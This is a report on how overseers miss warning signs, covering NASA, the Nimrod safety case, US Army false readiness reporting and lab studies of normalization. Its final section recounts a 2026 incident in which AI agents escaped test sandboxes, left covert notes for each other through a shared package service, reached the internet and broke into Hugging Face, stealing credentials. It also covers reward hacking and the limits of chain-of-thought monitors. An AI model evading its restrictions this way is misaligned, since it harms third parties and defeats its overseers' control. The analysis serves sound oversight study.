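The three weaknesses need different remedies. For independence, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed to the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. There, managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive technical requirements, because a separate authority with its own funding controls the requirements. The program had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Neither example isolates the effect of independence, because the Navy also trains its people intensively and the Air Force may have used more proven rockets.

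Fear of retaliation can undermine independence as much as funding can. A retired quality control specialist from the Reagan National tower told the NTSB that managers had discouraged reports because the reports made the tower "look bad", and that she had faced retaliation for raising safety concerns. The tower's operations manager, by contrast, described its safety culture before the accident as "robust".

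The aircraft operators' main problem was lack of access to data. PSA Airlines, which flew the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and collision alarms and found no special danger from helicopters at the airport, but it could not see the FAA's radar counts. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing program, and its own near-miss database contained no events near the airport. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners. One operator that found out during the investigation changed its procedures. That is a single case, but it suggests that some operators would have acted on the information if the FAA had shared it.

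The FAA had the data and the authority to move Route 4. It lacked a fixed definition of how close was too close, and someone to look for patterns. The NTSB recommended that the agency create such a definition and publish a database of close encounters, which would let outsiders count them too. A database would not have been enough for the controllers who had asked the FAA to move the route, because they also needed an answer from someone with the power to move it.

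## How reports stop being checkable

The FAA's radar tracks let journalists and investigators count close encounters near Washington without relying on the people who ran the airspace. Overseers often have no comparable data and can test a report only by asking its author. A report is checkable if someone other than its author can test its claims against independent evidence. It has to meet five conditions, which are easiest to see in an example.

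The claim that helicopters on Route 4 stayed below 200 feet could be checked. It gave a specific number, so a radar track above 200 feet would refute it. The radar tracks survived, and the NTSB could get them from the FAA without depending on the Army, whose pilots were flying the helicopters. The NTSB also had analysts who could read the tracks. They showed that about half of the flights examined went above 200 feet.

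A report can fail any of these conditions and still look the same. Words such as "safe" and "acceptable" are too vague to test unless someone defines them with a number. Organizations delete records or never make them. An overseer may be able to get the records only through the company that wrote the report, as was largely the case when Boeing's employees checked Boeing's designs for the FAA. An overseer may also have access but no staff with the time or skill to use it. An organization can narrow its definition of failure, as NASA did with cracked turbine blades, until hardly any result counts as a failure.

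A procedure from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2007) required projects to preserve important safety information "in a traceable way". The MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells projects to record which safety decisions they took, when and why. These rules help, but a reader can trace a claim through complete records and find that it rests only on someone's opinion, because the 2007 procedure allowed judgment as evidence, alongside tests and analysis.

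### From a test to a signature

The evidence behind a claim can weaken in stages. The table uses this report's own ordering, which ranks evidence by how much a reader has to take on trust. The example is an army battalion that must report whether its 60 trucks could move tomorrow.

| Evidence | What the battalion does | What the reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | Drives every truck | The trucks will run tomorrow as they did today |
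| Sampled test | Drives 10 trucks | The other 50 are like those 10 |
| Model or simulation | Predicts breakdowns from mileage and repair records | The records are accurate and the model suits these trucks |
| Analogy with earlier cases | Cites a similar battalion whose trucks ran well last year | Both battalions look after their trucks equally well |
| Signed statement | Has its commander certify that the trucks are ready | The commander knows, and would admit it if they weren't |

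Each step down the table has good reasons behind it. Driving 60 trucks uses fuel, wears out parts and ties up drivers. A model can draw on years of repair history that a single day's drive would not reveal. For new equipment, an analogy may be the only evidence available, and a signature makes someone answerable. The weaker kinds of evidence can also be more accurate. A well-tested model can be a better guide than a direct test under the wrong conditions.

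Problems arise when people build one of these steps on another. If all 10 trucks in a random sample run, as many as 14 of the 60 could still be broken, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose an analyst then builds a model from the sample, a second battalion cites the model's result as a precedent, and its commander signs a certificate based on the precedent. If each of these four substitutions has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and they fail independently, the chance that all four are sound is only about 66 percent. The certificate looks the same as one based on driving every truck. An overseer who asks what supports it will hear about the precedent, and will have to ask further to learn that the original evidence was a test of 10 trucks in another battalion.

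### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had entered a compartment beside one of the tanks and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialized in aviation, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

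Haddon-Cave concentrated on the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

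Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave concluded that it deliberately withheld how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

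BAE Systems' silence at the meetings was concealment, though Vaughan's structural secrecy can occur without it. But the unfinished hazards were in reports that the company had given to the project team, so its overseers could have found them by reading those reports. The MOD also had guidance on hiring an independent safety auditor, issued by the Safety Management Offices Group (2004) in June of the handover year, but Haddon-Cave found that the project team never properly appointed one.

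Several of the safety case's claims were specific enough to refute. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, lists the errors in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. BAE Systems and the project team had said that the compartment had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. They had said that the hot pipe was used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight for extra air conditioning. They had also relied on the pipe's insulation, which had gaps and was missing in places. A mechanic could have found the lack of a fire system and the gaps in the insulation by looking, and an experienced crew could have corrected the claim about when the pipe was used.

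The figure for fuel leaks was just as easy to test. The safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the aircraft in service were having about one leak a fortnight. For both figures to be right, nearly 3,000 Nimrods would have had to be in the air day and night. (The estimate may have referred to a single coupling, and each aircraft had many. That would narrow the gap, but the Military Aviation Authority still judged the estimate "far too optimistic".)

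Nobody made these checks, partly because the people best placed to make them did not have the document. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. The formal handover took place during a PowerPoint session.

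The deeper reason was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore gathered old design documents to confirm what they thought they already knew, a method that *The Nimrod Review* compared to archaeology, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. This method could not have worked well even if done carefully, because it could prove that the aircraft matched its design and still miss the danger. The most likely source of the fuel was a valve that overflowed during refueling, and the Military Aviation Authority points out that both the valve and the hot pipe were operating as designed.

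Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it sounded, because the aircraft had changed. Designers fitted the original hot pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refueling in the air in about 1989. The combination that probably destroyed XV230 had therefore existed for about 16 years when the safety case was finished. The fleet also had a history of fuel leaks, which *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes as normalization of deviance. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101, nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

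Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This relies a little on hindsight, since the evidence that made an overflow the most likely source of the fuel emerged only after the RAF's own inquiry. But the assessors did not need to know the exact source of the fuel, because they had the fire hazard on their list. According to Army Technology, the leader of the project team later told the inquest that an explosion in that compartment should have been rated higher than "improbable".

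### More training than there were days

The Nimrod's overseers seem to have believed their paperwork, but according to *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), the US Army produced reports that even their recipients did not believe. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers working at the US Army War College, held discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff at the Pentagon and former commanders of battalions and brigades.

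The reporting problem began with the Army requiring more training than companies had time to complete. A 2002 War College study found that the Army required 297 days of training of company commanders, who had only 256 days available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general examined how companies were coping with the cycle for preparing units to deploy. Companies could not complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of the 16 locations inspected.

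On the 2002 figures, a commander who did nothing but mandatory training could have finished about 86 percent of it. Combining some sessions might have raised this figure, but headquarters could have seen from its own list of requirements that a report of full compliance was doubtful. Units could rarely report anything less. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would look like a failure, because every other commander had reported 100.

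Wong and Gerras recount that officers usually began by denying they had ever made a false report, but after about 20 minutes they started giving examples. A captain described squads of nine in which one soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another unit, in a combat zone, gathered its soldiers around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls," and reported its quarterly training on sexual assault as done. Another captain reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he expected all of them to break down if he had to move them.

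Army rules required a supervisor to counsel each officer every quarter, and three people signed or initialed an evaluation form to confirm it. The sessions rarely happened, so officers made up the dates. They took care to avoid weekends, because a weekend date was one of the few errors a reader could have caught from the form alone.

Staff at the Pentagon knew about this. "Nobody believes the data," one told Wong and Gerras, and another said he had submitted inaccurate data himself in an earlier post. Wong and Gerras called the arrangement "mutually agreed deception". Unlike the Army's officers, the people in Vaughan's account of NASA sincerely believed that the hardware was safe, but both groups had grown used to departing from their own standards. Wong and Gerras argued that a first false signature might trouble an officer, but after many repetitions it became just another way of getting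 through the bureaucracy.

A report that would look the same whether or not it was true gives its reader almost no information. Suppose that half of all units are ready, that every ready unit reports that it is ready, and that 19 out of 20 unready units also report that they are ready. A report of readiness then raises the chance that a unit is ready from 50 percent to about 51. Ratings can also depend on the reporter's circumstances. One colonel said that assessments of allied forces dropped when a new American unit arrived to train them and rose as that unit prepared to leave.

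An overseer who knows that some reports are false still has to work out which ones to trust. One officer said that units reported enemy contact and casualties promptly and accurately because they understood what those reports were for. But officers disagreed about which reports were important, so headquarters couldn't simply trust the important ones and ignore the rest. Some thought it harmless to leave out the accidental firing of a weapon, and others considered it a serious breach of discipline. One captain changed a distance in a report on a possible brain injury from a bomb because he feared that losing the injured lieutenant would leave his soldiers without a leader.

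These discussions are good evidence that false certification was familiar and widely tolerated among the officers who took part, but they don't establish how common it was across the Army. Wong and Gerras gave no exact number of participants, did not describe how they chose them, and did not compare reports with what units had done. They pressed officers who at first denied lying, which may have drawn out the truth but may also have encouraged people to describe ordinary shortcuts as lies. Their claim that officers lie "in the routine performance of their duties" is therefore broader than their method can support. But the training figures and the inspector general's findings, which do not depend on these conversations, make some false reporting very likely wherever units claimed full compliance.

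An earlier War College study, from 1970, had described inaccurate reporting as "rampant throughout the Army". Wong and Gerras recommended cutting the number of requirements and checking minor ones by sampling or audit, so that officers would sign only for things that mattered.

### Why paperwork can grow while knowledge shrinks

Audits can turn into paperwork. In *The Audit Society*, Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described an "explosion" of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced the growth to political demands that organizations account for themselves. His subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to checks that reassure people whether or not anyone learns much about the work.

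In a hospital, for example, an outside auditor usually can't judge an operation, so she checks whether there is a procedure for operations and a signed record that staff followed it. Staff learn to produce good records, which takes time they could have spent with patients. When something goes wrong, the natural response is to add another procedure, which needs its own record. The records accumulate, and the people who read them may know less and less about surgery.

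Both the Nimrod's safety case and the Army's training reports fit parts of this pattern. Wong and Gerras found that the Army readily created requirements and was very reluctant to drop old ones, and that each requirement had a sponsor who sincerely thought it necessary. Human Factors 101 notes that the Nimrod safety case diverted resources from managing safety, and that consultants' fees for a second one exceeded £3 million. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector who had complained to an earlier rail crash inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

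Power's thesis has had critics, including Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, a reconsideration of his book, accepted that many of its claims needed more empirical support and that researchers had yet to show that the audit explosion extended beyond Britain. Critics also questioned how the effects of auditing persist and change. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, responded with a model he had published in 2021 of how organizations build audit trails.

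The Nimrod and Army cases also show that the thesis can be taken too far. The Nimrod project had too much paper, but it also had too little auditing. Its independent adviser had not read the reports, and nobody had properly appointed an auditor. In the Army's case, the clearest figure, none out of 16, came from an official inspection. The inspector general asked whether companies could do the work, which a certificate of completed training could not have shown.

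Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the MOD to keep them. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove an aircraft safe. He also recommended giving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major part in writing them. The MOD accepted almost all of his recommendations, but the Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases were all too often just a place to store evidence, with no clear argument connecting that evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe.

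## Experiments on why gradual change goes unnoticed

The overseers in these cases had deadlines, depended on other people's data and sometimes had reasons not to look closely, so the cases can't show whether people accept a departure more easily just because it developed slowly. An experiment can test this by showing two groups the same final departure and varying only how gradually it develops.

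### Approving estimates that crept upward

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) describes the closest laboratory match to an overseer approving reports. In the first study, 76 people, mostly students, judged estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. Each saw 16 photographs with an estimate under each. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

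Every jar held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates. The gradual group approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for the abrupt group.

Gino and Bazerman modeled the reviewers' pay on that of an auditor paid by the client being audited. Reviewers earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved. A computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 for approving an estimate that was off by more than 10 percent. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so a purely selfish reviewer would have approved it in either group. Because both groups faced the same terms, money can't account for the difference between them.

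Three more studies varied the task and the pay.

| Study | People | Reviewers' pay | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 148 in total | As in study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | (same study) | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

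In the second study, reviewers stopped after round 12 and estimated the next four jars themselves. The gradual group's average was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23. Slow inflation had apparently raised people's own estimates by about a dollar, but an estimate of $14 is within 10 percent of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.70. Like the Army officers who signed false training reports, many of the people who signed probably did not believe the figure.

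The third study tested whether the gradual group had noticed anything wrong. Its members decided faster, in 5.6 seconds on average compared with 7.4, and afterward completed fewer word fragments as words like "fraud" and "cheat". In the fourth study, reviewers earned money only for being right, and approvals fell steeply in both groups, though a gap remained.

The theory does not explain well why only 26 percent of the gradual group in the first study approved the estimate in round 11, when 61 percent approved an almost identical one in round 12. For this group, the round 11 estimate had risen by about 40 cents, as in earlier rounds. Gino and Bazerman suggested that reviewers might have grown less sensitive as violations repeated, but that would more naturally produce a steady rise in approvals than a sudden doubling.

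The whole paper is now in serious doubt. Bazerman reported in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from it, which did not confirm the results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators disclose where the data in their joint papers came from. According to his entries there, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had access to the raw data.

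Harvard Business School separately concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, according to The Atlantic. She denies wrongdoing. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, and the failed replication is a better reason to doubt it. One failed replication doesn't prove that slow change has no effect on reviewers, but it means that the best-known experiment on the question provides little evidence.

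Experiments on a related question, whether people slide gradually into misconduct of their own, do not fill the gap, and their results conflict. Welsh and colleagues found in four experiments that people do, according to a summary by Australia's Police Registration and Services Board. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs describes four other experiments that suggest they do not.

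One study, *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020), did use professional overseers. About 80 auditors from two large accounting firms rated the risk of fraud at a fictional company on a scale from 0 to 7. Those who read that the company's controller had broken a minor rule by giving old marketing items to employees rated the risk at 4.66, and those who read that he had kept the rule rated it at 4.59. The auditors evidently did not treat a small departure as a warning of larger ones. They may have been right, because in a companion experiment with controllers and executive business students, breaking the same rule did not make people more willing to misreport earnings. However, the study included only one minor violation, so it could not test how auditors respond to a series of them.

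### Near misses that look like successes

When NASA reviewers judged the decisions behind a flight, they already knew how it had ended. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how a lucky ending affects such judgments. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure.

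*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes the experiment's scenario, in which the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft, under time pressure, skipped a peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused trouble after launch, and the mission survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position. Participants rated this manager about as highly as one whose spacecraft had no trouble, and much more highly than one who lost the spacecraft. Both the students and the NASA personnel rated the managers this way.

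In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a likely sandstorm. Dillon and Tinsley told all of them that a severe storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier storms that had done no damage. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

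Some change in judgment would be reasonable, because surviving a storm is weak evidence that storms are survivable. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. If that is right, asking an overseer for a probability may not reveal that they have relaxed, because they could give the same number as last year and still accept a risk they would have refused then.

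The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, found a similar effect for floods and hurricanes. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after going through a near miss.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became more cautious after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. This suggests that organizations could make reviewers more cautious just by changing how they describe near misses. For example, NASA could have described an eroded O-ring as a seal that might have failed, instead of one that had worked despite the damage.

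These findings come largely from one group of researchers. Agreement among one group's studies is less reassuring than it looks, since Gino and Bazerman also reported four studies that agreed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a large project that repeated work from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, of which about 49 percent replicated.

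Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, could not reproduce a related finding that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems. This failure counts only indirectly against Dillon and Tinsley's work, because they asked about a manager's competence and about willingness to take risks, not about ethics.

### When problems become rarer

People can also become stricter as conditions change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. When that share fell to 6 percent for some participants, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

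The effect also appeared when people looked for threatening faces and when they judged whether research proposals were ethical, which is an overseer's task. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants started rejecting harmless ones. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it, and neither did instructing and paying them to stay consistent. It also appeared when blue dots suddenly became rare, so the change did not have to be gradual.

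When Levari and his colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, people stopped calling borderline dots blue. This resembles normalization, in which people come to accept what they once rejected, while the response to rarer blue dots looks like the opposite. In both cases people seem to have judged each dot against the others they had seen recently, so whether the standard loosens or tightens depends on whether problems are becoming more or less common. Burned O-rings became more common during 1985, and by the end of the year NASA no longer counted them as anomalies. If the burns had been getting rarer, the dot experiments suggest that engineers would have worried about smaller and smaller marks.

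This makes a count of reported problems hard to interpret. If reviewers narrow their definition of a problem as problems multiply and broaden it as problems disappear, the count can stay level while the system gets much worse or much better. Only a count that uses a fixed definition would reveal the change.

### Missing what seldom appears

In the dot experiments, people saw every item clearly and had to classify it, but an overseer often has to find the problem first. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, searchers missed 7 percent of the tools. When one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30 percent.

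The effect also occurs in skilled work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal caseload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12 percent of the cancers.

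Dismissing doubtful signs can be sensible when real problems are rare. Suppose a shadow is ten times as likely to appear on a scan with cancer as on one without. If half of all scans show cancer, the chance of cancer is 91 percent when the shadow is present. If only 1 in 100 does, the chance is about 9 percent. In the second case, a radiologist who disregards the shadow will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the cancers that have no other visible sign.

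Rarity therefore made people more willing to say "blue" in one task and less willing to say "tool" in the other. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) traced much of this conflict to whether people were told after each judgment if they had been right. People became more reluctant to report a rare target when they got feedback, and widened the category when they did not.

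Some overseers see how their decisions turn out, and others don't. Each safe return of a shuttle seemed to confirm the decision to launch, and such feedback should make reviewers slower to raise an alarm. An ethics committee that never learns what became of the proposals it rejected is closer to the dot experiment, and may grow stricter as serious cases disappear. These are inferences from simple tasks, and nobody has tested them in a setting like NASA's readiness reviews.

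### From lone judges to organizations

Participants in most of these experiments worked alone for an hour or so, relied on memory and stood to lose a few dollars. NASA's engineers measured burns to a thousandth of an inch and had records going back to 1981. Faulty perception is therefore a poor explanation for what happened to the booster joint, where everyone could look up the original standard of no erosion. The experiments are more relevant to the next step, in which reviewers decided whether a burn of known depth was acceptable. The records did not prevent mistakes there, because reviewers could compare the burn with recent ones in the "experience base".

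Working in a team can correct a drifting judgment or entrench it. A colleague who has not followed the case may notice the latest departure more easily, much like the group that saw the estimates jump. But several participants in the Challenger teleconference kept relevant information to themselves. Reviewers in organizations also work with their precedents for years, and their careers depend on them. A one-hour laboratory session does not reproduce these pressures, and its small stakes could make the effects look larger or smaller than they are at work.

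The findings apply best to jobs that resemble the experiment, where one person judges a long series of items that are nearly always harmless. Radiologists do this kind of work, as did the FAA reviewers who judged automated reports of risky encounters one at a time. The findings apply less well to monthly committee decisions, where members have charts and a week to prepare.

The evidence for remedies is similarly uneven. The mammogram study gives the firmest support. The same cancers were easier to find when cancer was common, which is part of the case for planting test cases among real ones, although raising the share of positives also tends to produce more false alarms. Describing near misses as disasters that almost happened has some experimental support and takes very little effort. Paying reviewers for accuracy instead of approval produced the largest improvement in Gino and Bazerman's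 results, but after the failed replication this remedy needs support from other evidence. Urging people to be consistent did not work in the dot experiments, even with money at stake. Showing a written limit next to each new case might work better, provided reviewers can't replace the limit with last year's results.

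## Missed warning signs from AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands and opening files. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents break the same restrictions more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI later published a dated account of what its agents did and, in less detail, what its employees noticed, so we can follow the warning signs almost day by day.

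The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for this test to see what the models could do without them. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. But the agents still needed to install software, and they got it through a package service they all shared.

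### What OpenAI's staff saw

The trouble began in training, two months before the test. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to break into the package service, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, whose task was also missing a file, left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the package service into an unauthorized message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

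The table shows when people at OpenAI learned that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
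| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its security tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

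Training continued after the late-May observation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from an OpenAI talk. On 11 June the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model, which had access to the package service and could read the messages that earlier agents had left. This model later led the attack.

The early July repairs held for about a day after the tests resumed. On 8 July agents reached the internet through another flaw in the package service and started a new message board there. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Over the next two days they spread to dozens of servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code.

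The attack on Hugging Face triggered none of the alerts in OpenAI's account. The 19 July alert went off because agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them after an intruder used them. This led the two companies to realize that they were probably investigating the same incident.

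OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". The summary mentions the late-May observation, but its timeline leaves out the alert of 27 June. That alert is harder to excuse because by then responders had found the message board and knew which test the agents were taking, and they let the run continue. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), also published on 26 August, reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

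### Lost information, a new hazard or normalization

The best-supported explanation is that information did not reach the people who needed it. At least two groups inside OpenAI had come across the message board before 5 July, but the people leading the response that day did not know it existed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone hid it from them, so this looks like structural secrecy.

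OpenAI says one reason the information may have stalled is that the behavior did not fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. Security teams look for break-ins, while agents leaving one another notes would more naturally fall to researchers who study whether models behave as intended. The source of the June alert probably also contributed. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so responders who traced the scanning to ExploitGym may have thought they had explained it.

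OpenAI's July response was vigorous but narrow. It removed the shared credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the package service. Like NASA's stronger leak check in 1985, the repair dealt with a real fault. But the agents had been looking for any way around their restrictions, and closing one route did not address that behavior. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, because the people in charge of the response did not know it was important.

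OpenAI also presented the break-in as a new kind of hazard, calling it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorization. The agents did exploit previously unknown flaws in the package service. Novelty is a reasonable excuse for the sandbox failure in May, but a weaker one for restarting the tests in July, because by then people at the company had already seen agents communicate and reach the internet without permission.

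Normalization of deviance is harder to establish. The decision of 27 June outwardly resembles the cycle that Vaughan found at NASA, since a signal appeared, responders reviewed it, and the activity continued. But this was one decision, and eight days later responders reacted much more strongly to worse damage. To call it normalization, we would need to know that staff had come to accept such behavior because it had done no harm.

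The published record contains almost nothing about what OpenAI's employees thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report included essentially none of their reasoning. This is a serious gap in applying Vaughan's idea, because her account of Challenger rests on NASA's internal documents. Outside investigators could not fill it because their assignment did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

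The label fits better when applied to the agents' cheating in general. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and "reward hacking" means earning the reward in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI described it as a common, long-standing problem found in every leading language model. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as looking up the answer on a public website, and developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut. Like tile damage on the shuttle, reward hacking was familiar, usually harmless and hard to define.

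Overseers can easily mistake a serious departure for one more example of a familiar problem. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test to access the original, copied it exactly and received its reward, which made similar behavior more likely. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI saw cases like this at the time and dismissed them as ordinary cheating.

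### Misconduct measured after the event

OpenAI did not measure how the agents' behavior had changed during training until after the break-in. Its researchers then reviewed millions of records of training and test runs, including the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. They found that in one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system.

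The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level during that run, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. An overseer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

Before agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI used automated monitors to check chains of thought in many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

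That claim deserves some caution because, for the retrospective review, OpenAI had improved its monitors to catch this kind of behavior, using what its investigators had learned from the incident. Monitors adjusted this way ought to catch the incident, but their success is much weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one. More than a day of warning is also far less than OpenAI actually had. A tool raised an alarm on 27 June and people investigated it correctly, but the run continued.

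A change in OpenAI's rules for responders may therefore matter more than the better monitors. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responders in June, who let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, would have needed a reason to do so under the new rule if someone had classed the alert as that severe.

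### When agents produce the record

OpenAI invited METR, a research organization that assesses risks from AI, to study the agents' behavior. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Spending ten seconds on each would take one person 24 eight-hour days, not counting the agents' much longer transcripts.

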